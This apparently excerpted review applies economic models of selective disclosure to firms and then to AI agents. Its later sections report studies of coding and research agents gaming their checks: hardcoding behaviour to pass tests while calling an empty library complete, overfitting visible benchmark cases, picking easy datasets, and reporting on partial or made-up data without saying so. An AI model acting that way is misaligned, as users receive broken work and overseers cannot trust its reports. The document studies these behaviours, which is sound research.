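How well these remedies would work depends on whether people behave as the model assumes. It assumes that agents withhold bad results, that observers discount silence by the right amount, and that the prospect of withholding changes which project an agent picks. Economists have often tested the first two assumptions in the laboratory. There is less evidence on project choice, and it comes from companies.

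### Withholding bad results

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play a disclosure game for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

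Everyone knew that the sender had seen the number, so unravelling should have led senders to report every number above 1. They reported a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 11% of the time. Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers guessed too high when the sender reported nothing.

People also withhold too much when the observer makes no mistakes. In Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, subjects play workers who differ in productivity and can pay to reveal it. A computer pays each worker who reveals according to her productivity, minus the cost of revealing. Each worker who conceals gets the average productivity of everyone who concealed, so the computer always values silence correctly. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers with a similar game, only slightly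 more than half of workers revealed, although the theory predicted 83%.

They attribute the gap to limited depth of reasoning. The most productive workers don't need to think much about anyone else to see that they gain by revealing their productivity. The less productive a worker is, the more steps of the unravelling argument she must work through to see that she gains too.

To test this explanation, Benndorf and colleagues gave some groups five minutes to watch one another's current choices and change their own. They also lowered the cost of revealing in some groups, so that one worker's mistaken silence could not stop the unravelling. Both changes increased disclosure, although the statistical evidence for one was weak. With both changes, 95% of workers revealed.

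An agent choosing between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6 needs much less of this reasoning, because it only has to realize that it would show a 6 and hide a 0. The experiments leave little doubt that people show very good results and hide very bad ones. People made mistakes mainly with results in between.

Companies and institutions also disclose results selectively. Jin and colleagues cite studies showing that business schools are less likely to display poor rankings on their websites than good ones, and that film studios keep weaker films from critics until release. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, all the low-fat products in one study carried them, while less healthy products often did not.

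### How observers interpret silence

When receivers in the secret-number game got no feedback and kept the same role throughout, they guessed 2.24 on average if the sender stayed silent. The true average was 1.73. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, so receivers lowered their guesses by about 60% of the correct amount.

Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. They thought senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true figure was 42%. Senders understood receivers better, predicting that they would guess 2.27 on average.

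Receivers became more accurate when they were told the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds with this feedback, they guessed 1.50 on average when the sender stayed silent, and the true average was 1.46. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not make receivers noticeably more accurate, nor did showing them how often senders had reported each number.

Such feedback is scarce in the situations the project model describes. A voter may learn how a policy turned out only years later, and sees few incumbents in a lifetime. Professional investors see many more firms, so they may interpret a firm's silence differently from undergraduates.

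Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, found even more trusting receivers. They compared a game with one secret number to a game with two, in which the sender could report both, one or neither. Senders reported the 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time with two numbers, up from 16.5% with one, because they expected receivers to become more suspicious, particularly on seeing one number without the other. But receivers' beliefs hardly changed, and their guesses after silence stayed close to 3 in both games.

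Observers were more wary in other experiments. In *Does voluntary information disclosure lead to less cooperation than ...*, by Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon, one player decides whether to cooperate before the other does, and the second player can disclose information beforehand. First players correctly took non-disclosure as a bad sign and cooperated less than half as often after it. In the market experiment in *Strategic Disclosure of Risky Prospects*, sellers disclosed one of a gamble's two possible outcomes. Buyers paid more, relative to the gamble's expected value, when they saw the higher outcome. But they bid less when sellers could choose which outcome to show, so they made some allowance for the sellers' motives.

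A silent sender in the secret-number games is always choosing to withhold the number, but a silent agent in the project model may have no evidence to show. Farina and Leccese cite two older experiments, by King and Wallin and by Dickhaut and colleagues, in which the sender might be uninformed. The results broadly matched the theory, so the trust seen in the secret-number games may not carry over fully to the project model.

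Some evidence from real markets suggests that buyers are too trusting. Film audiences do not fully allow for the fact that films withheld from critics tend to be worse. Benndorf and colleagues also cite a study of house sales in which owners lowered their asking prices only once they had to disclose energy efficiency. The effect was stronger for owners who had not disclosed it voluntarily.

### What a trusting observer does to the choice of project

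To see what trust would change, we can return to Ben-Porath and colleagues' example, in which project G yields a certain 4 and project F yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. The calculations that follow are not theirs and do not come from any of the experiments. Let α = 0 and q1 = ½, and suppose the observer always takes silence to mean 3, the average outcome of F.

If the agent chooses F, the observer's belief averages

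½·3 + ½(½·3 + ½·6) = 3.75.

If the agent chooses G, the average is ½·3 + ½·4 = 3.5. The agent still picks F, as it does with a correct observer, but the observer now believes the outcome is worth 3.75 on average, when the true average is 3.

The agent would still choose F if the observer were less trusting. If the observer made 60% of the correct discount, as the receivers without feedback did, it would take silence to mean 2.4 instead of the correct 2. The agent would then get 3.3 from F and 3.2 from G, and the observer would overestimate the outcome by 0.3.

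Trust does more harm when evidence is common, because an observer who keeps taking silence to mean 3 never becomes suspicious enough to push the agent back towards G.

| Evidence probability q1 | Average outcome, correct observer | Average outcome, trusting observer | Trusting observer's average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.13 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 3 | 4.35 |
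| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4.50 |

Trust also changes who gains from being free to withhold results. When q1 is above two thirds, a trusting observer values F at more than 4 on average, so the agent would no longer want to commit to G.

This affects the choice of remedy, because making evidence certain restores the first-best choice only if the observer draws the right conclusion from silence. Compulsory publication works even if the observer is not skeptical. With q1 = ½ and silence still read as 3, an agent that must publish its evidence gets 3 on average from F and 3.5 from G, so it picks G. The payoffs are the same if a challenger has equal access to the evidence.

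An observer who is too suspicious can improve the agent's choice. If the observer takes silence to mean an outcome of 1, the agent can expect 2.25 from F and 2.5 from G, so it picks G. But the observer then underestimates G, valuing its outcome of 4 at 2.5 on average.

### Evidence on the choice itself

In the secret-number experiments, the computer picked the number and the sender could not influence it. There is no known laboratory test in which people choose a project and then decide whether to show its result. Such a test could let subjects choose between projects F and G and give them evidence of the result half the time. One group could hide bad results, while a computer would publish all the results the other group had evidence of. The model predicts that, if pay depends only on the observer's belief, the group that can hide results will choose F and the other group will choose G.

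Company data show that managers change how they invest when they expect investors to judge them on earnings. In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, many managers said they would cut research or advertising to reach an earnings target. But firms have to publish their earnings, so this behavior is closer to Stein's model than to the temptation to gamble and hide a failure.

Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, combined the accounts of listed American firms from 1999 to 2015 with records of firms that later had to correct their earnings. Firms spent about 2.5% less on intangible investment, which includes research and building up the organization, in periods when they overstated their earnings.

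Terry and colleagues model managers who own shares but also want to beat an earnings target and avoid large swings in earnings. Managers can misreport earnings and risk punishment, or they can change how much they invest. The researchers chose the model's parameters to match the patterns in the data, then used it to calculate what would happen under other rules.

If punishment became so severe that nobody misreported, managers would distort investment more. Reported earnings would be accurate but would reveal less about a firm's long-run value. The cost of capital would rise by 0.3 percentage points, and average firm value would fall by 5.7%. Social welfare would hardly change, because managers in the model would also invest more on average, which benefits other firms.

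In the model, though, tougher penalties for misreporting raise firm value until they reach about 2.3 times the estimated level, and lower it only beyond that. The size of the loss from eliminating misreporting is also uncertain. An earlier version of *Information versus Investment* put it at 1%.

Terry and colleagues also calculated that firm value would rise by 2.4% if managers had no short-term incentives, and so no reason to misreport earnings or distort investment. Of their cases, this is the closest to paying managers only for the final outcome. But the gain comes from removing all short-term pressure, so it does not measure the loss from selective disclosure.

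Many firms voluntarily report an adjusted earnings figure alongside the one calculated under standard accounting rules (GAAP). The adjusted figure leaves out items such as one-off costs. In 2017, 97% of S&P 500 companies reported at least one adjusted measure. These adjustments can make earnings more informative, but managers can also use them to make the firm look more profitable. McClure and Zakolyukina (2021), in *Non-GAAP Reporting and Investment*, estimate that about a third of the average adjustment is bias. In their model, banning this bias would reduce excessive investment and raise firm value by just under 1%.

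| Estimate | Change in the rules or incentives | Change in average firm value |
|---|---|---|
| Terry and colleagues | No misreporting, short-term incentives remain | −5.7% |
| Earlier version of *Information versus Investment* | No misreporting | −1% |
| Terry and colleagues | No short-term incentives | +2.4% |
| McClure and Zakolyukina | No bias in voluntary adjusted earnings | Just under +1% |

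Banning false or biased reports has opposite effects in the two models because they link reporting to investment differently. In Terry and colleagues' model, misreporting and distorting investment are alternative ways to reach the same target, so preventing one encourages the other. In McClure and Zakolyukina's model, inflated figures help managers hide wasteful investment, so preventing the inflation also reduces the waste. Neither model includes a manager who picks a riskier project because she could stay silent about a failure.

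### Firms that commit to publishing forecasts

Davis and colleagues found that firms that commit to issuing earnings forecasts allocate capital more efficiently and use their investment opportunities more profitably. The project model suggests this is partly because a firm that keeps such a commitment has to publish bad forecasts as well as good ones, which brings it closer to non-selective disclosure. In the model of Edmans and colleagues, however, committing to report earnings more often can reduce long-term investment.

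However, firms choose whether to make this commitment. A manager with good projects has less bad news to fear, so she may be more willing to promise regular forecasts. Better investment would then lead to the commitment rather than result from it.

Some managers may also be more likely both to publish forecasts and to invest well. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Corporate Innovation*, San treats frequent and detailed forecasts as a sign that a chief executive is future-oriented. Across 26,364 firms in 27 countries, those whose chief executives scored higher on this measure received more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. If far-sightedness explains both the forecasts and the patents, forcing other firms to publish forecasts would not make them more innovative.

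Davis and colleagues tried to correct for firms choosing whether to commit. Their result also held when they controlled for the quality of financial reporting and for fixed differences between firms. Controlling for fixed differences removes the effect of anything about a firm that stays the same over time, but not the effect of, for example, a new chief executive who starts issuing forecasts and also picks better projects.

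## Do AI agents favour approaches whose results are easy to check?

The evidence so far comes from people and firms. AI agents that write code or analyse data also choose how to do a task and then report on it. No known publication applies Ben-Porath and colleagues' model to these systems, so carrying it over is an analogy. It needs three conditions:

- The agent's reward, or its continued use, depends on what an observer believes about its work.
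- The agent can leave results out of its report.
- The observer does not fully see which approach the agent took.

A user might ask a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to stop a program from crashing. The agent can redesign the faulty component or write a quick patch that passes the available tests. Here the approach is the project, and x is the change's eventual value to the user. A test run is the evidence, and q is the chance that the available tests can prove the outcome. The outcome weight α is large only if later failures affect the agent's reward, so it is close to zero for an agent that is graded once, at the end of the task.

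The two approaches probably differ in q, because the tests were written for the old design. Suppose the redesign is certain to be worth 8, but the tests can prove this only 10% of the time. The patch is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, and the tests can prove its value 80% of the time. Let α = 0.1. If the observer expects the patch, they value an undisclosed result at 1. The agent then gets 3 on average from the patch and 2.33 from secretly switching to the redesign, so it stays with the patch. If the observer expects the redesign, they value an undisclosed result at 8, and the agent chooses the redesign. Both choices are therefore equilibria, as in the earlier examples with unequal evidence probabilities.

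An automated scorer removes the better one. Suppose it credits whatever value the tests confirm and gives zero otherwise. The silence belief is then fixed at 0, and the agent's payoff from project F is

[α + (1−α)q_F] × E_F(x).

The formula gives 2.46 for the patch and 1.52 for the redesign. The redesign would have to be worth about 13 before the agent chose it. A human observer might learn to think well of an agent that shows no results, but this scorer can't. An agent graded this way would favour work that is easy to check, but it wouldn't seek risk, because no outcome is below 0 and so the formula doesn't reward spread.

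The nearest existing theory, found in two papers, does not model an agent that picks a project because it could later show a success and hide a failure. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI agents whose abilities and preferences are unknown. An agent can fail an evaluation on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond it, so it can withhold evidence but not forge it. That evidence is about what kind of agent it is, rather than how a project turned out, and the designer commits in advance to a rule for rewarding the agent. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, adds hidden actions and monitoring over time, but the designer decides how to use the evidence that monitoring produces.

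### How much a passing test proves

A test result does not prove the outcome, although the analogy treats it as proof. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know who had written each patch.

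The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what they can do.

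This comparison shows that an observer who looks only at test results would overrate many patches. It tests none of the three conditions and doesn't show that the agents preferred approaches that tests could confirm.

Tests also reject good work. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged some tasks as too strict and used a language model to loosen their tests. Of the patches that had failed only those tests, 61% then passed. Such strict tests could also fail a sound redesign, which would push an agent further towards the patch.

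### What agents build when they can run the checker

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, come closest to observing the choice of approach directly. They asked a commercial coding agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of reusable components. They scored the result with 222 behavioural tests, run on a small demonstration app. In some runs, the agent could use these tests as it worked and see which ones failed, but could not see the test code. In the others, it had no access to the tests.

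An agent can pass every test by writing the table's behaviour directly into the demonstration app, leaving the library the user asked for useless or missing. Ma and colleagues checked whether the app used the library for four of the table's functions, such as sorting and selecting rows.

| Access to the tests | Model | Scores out of 222 | Runs in which the app bypassed the library for at least one function |
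|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the same warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

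The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it produced a real library. To confirm that the other libraries were idle, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of them. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled. In a Claude run with the same total score, disabling that code caused 12 of the 29 to fail.

The experiment is relevant to the condition that the observer does not see the approach, because the score alone cannot distinguish the two designs. It more closely matches the earlier case in which one part of the result is more visible than another. It does not test selective disclosure, since the agents had no say over whether the final score was reported. The net harm is also hard to judge, because agents without the tests built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. Eighteen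 runs on one task are too few to show how common the pattern is.

*AgentSWE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a benchmark where coding agents build or improve other agents. One system built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the cases its builder could see and 28.3 on held-back cases. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a smaller version of it wrote rules that matched keywords in the visible cases to ready-made instructions. These rules raised scores on the visible cases by 59.4 and 8.1 points and lowered scores on the held-back cases by about 15 points. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same figures, so they do not show that either model expected to be judged on the visible cases alone.

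There is also evidence that agents do not generally sacrifice sound design to pass tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. If agents had passed earlier checks with poor designs, later requests should have been much harder to complete on their code than on code by human developers. But when the earlier code had passed its checks, success rates on the next request differed by less than about four percentage points between agent and human code for every model tested. These agents never had access to the tests that graded them, however, so they could not tailor their code to those tests as the agents in Ma and colleagues' study could.

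### Which results research agents report

Agents that do research have more freedom to leave things out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on invented tasks. In one test, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets for evaluating its method before it knew how the method would perform. The datasets had meaningless names, and in one condition the system also saw the best score so far on each, which was higher for easier datasets.

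Without the scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets about equally often from all five difficulty levels. When it could see the scores, the easiest level's share of its choices rose from 18% to 47%, and the two hardest levels' combined share fell from about 41% to 25%. The theory would predict this shift in an agent that chooses datasets to get an impressive score to show. But a simple rule of picking the highest scores on the list would have the same effect, and a high previous score is also harder to beat. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. It picked the first four on the list 82.4% of the time, whatever their difficulty.

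In another test, each system chose from five finished experiments. The researchers had swapped the final test scores so that the experiments with the best training and validation results had the worst test scores. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best test score and the worst other results 49% of the time, compared with 0% when all the scores agreed. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems therefore let the final test score influence which experiment went forward, which inflates reported performance. This is direct evidence about cases where agents can leave results out, although the systems' designers had built in the selection step.

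Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied the same process in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each agent a real dataset and a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. Its instructions called for rigorous analysis but also gave it a prior opinion on the question.

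Agents with opposite opinions obtained almost the same results in the first round. Their results drifted apart as each agent used earlier findings to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when the agents chose which analysis to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, but a smaller gap remained.

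Reviewers who saw a summary of the reported analysis rarely objected. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses, and panels of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40 by majority. So an observer can be unable to see the approach even when the report is accurate and the method is defensible. The study did not link the agents' reward to anyone's belief. The agents' motive came from their assigned opinions, and Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which merely hinting at a preferred direction shifted results only modestly.

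Unlike the manager in the original model, AI agents usually leave a full record of their work, which helps auditors. In *The More You Automate*, an AI auditor that read only the finished paper detected faults such as selective reporting with 51.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%.

### Selected evidence and false evidence

The disclosure model assumes that evidence cannot be forged, so it does not cover cheating on a scorer. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists several ways to cheat in its audit rules, such as copying the real fix from a hidden source or weakening a test so that it passes. If an agent claims that tests passed but the record contains no such run, the rules put this in a separate category, because the claim misleads the reader without changing the score.

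Some of the behaviour described above also crosses this line. Several agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment claimed to have produced a complete library when their code did not contain one. In *The More You Automate*, both systems sometimes evaluated their methods on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in their papers. An observer who took those scores as results on the full dataset would be wrong about what the evidence proved, which cannot happen in the model.

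An agent's own tests are harder to classify. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches in which agents had added or changed tests. In 52% of them, the agent wrote all the tests that remained in the patch after it had finished the necessary code. Only 8.7% came with a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. A test written to fit finished code may be weak evidence that the code works, even if the agent wrote it in good faith.

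### Training models to give checkable answers

Training in prover–verifier games explicitly ties a model's reward to an observer's belief. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers rewarded one model, the prover, for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, found convincing. People also found the resulting solutions easier to check. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. The gap narrowed in later rounds of training.

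This resembles the earlier result that an agent may accept a worse project because it is more likely to yield evidence, except that the prover had no results to hide and the verifier saw the whole solution. The legibility tax may also be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. Legibility improved without loss of accuracy. The paper adds that the original tax may have arisen partly because the prover did not reason step by step before writing its answer. If someone else can produce the evidence afterwards, the agent has less reason to choose an approach because it is easy to check.

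### Habit or anticipation

In the theory, the agent chooses a project because it foresees which results it will be able to show. A language model could behave the same way out of habit, if training rewarded it for passing tests and it now writes whatever tends to pass them. The reward formula would then describe how the model was trained rather than anything the model calculates.

Much of the evidence points to habit or error. Agent Laboratory favoured whichever datasets came first on the list, and its choice of which performance measures to report depended partly on the order in which its instructions named the two options. With one order, it reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the second would have made it look better. With the order reversed, it usually reported both. Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents declare a task finished once their own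 tests pass, even if those tests miss a mistake. When they asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the answers were right 53% of the time, and an agent that cannot tell its work has failed is not hiding the failure. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), agents that submitted a wrong fix tended to arrive at the same one in repeated runs, which is also consistent with habit or error.

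The strongest sign of anticipation is in the reasoning that Ma and colleagues recorded, where one GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". It left three of the four functions out of the library, yet described the library as complete when it finished. Ma and colleagues leave open whether such agents knowingly exploited the tests or failed to notice what was missing. Their experiment varied whether agents could run the tests, but not whether they could withhold the results. If agents had to publish every result, one that anticipates disclosure should change its approach, while one acting out of habit should not.
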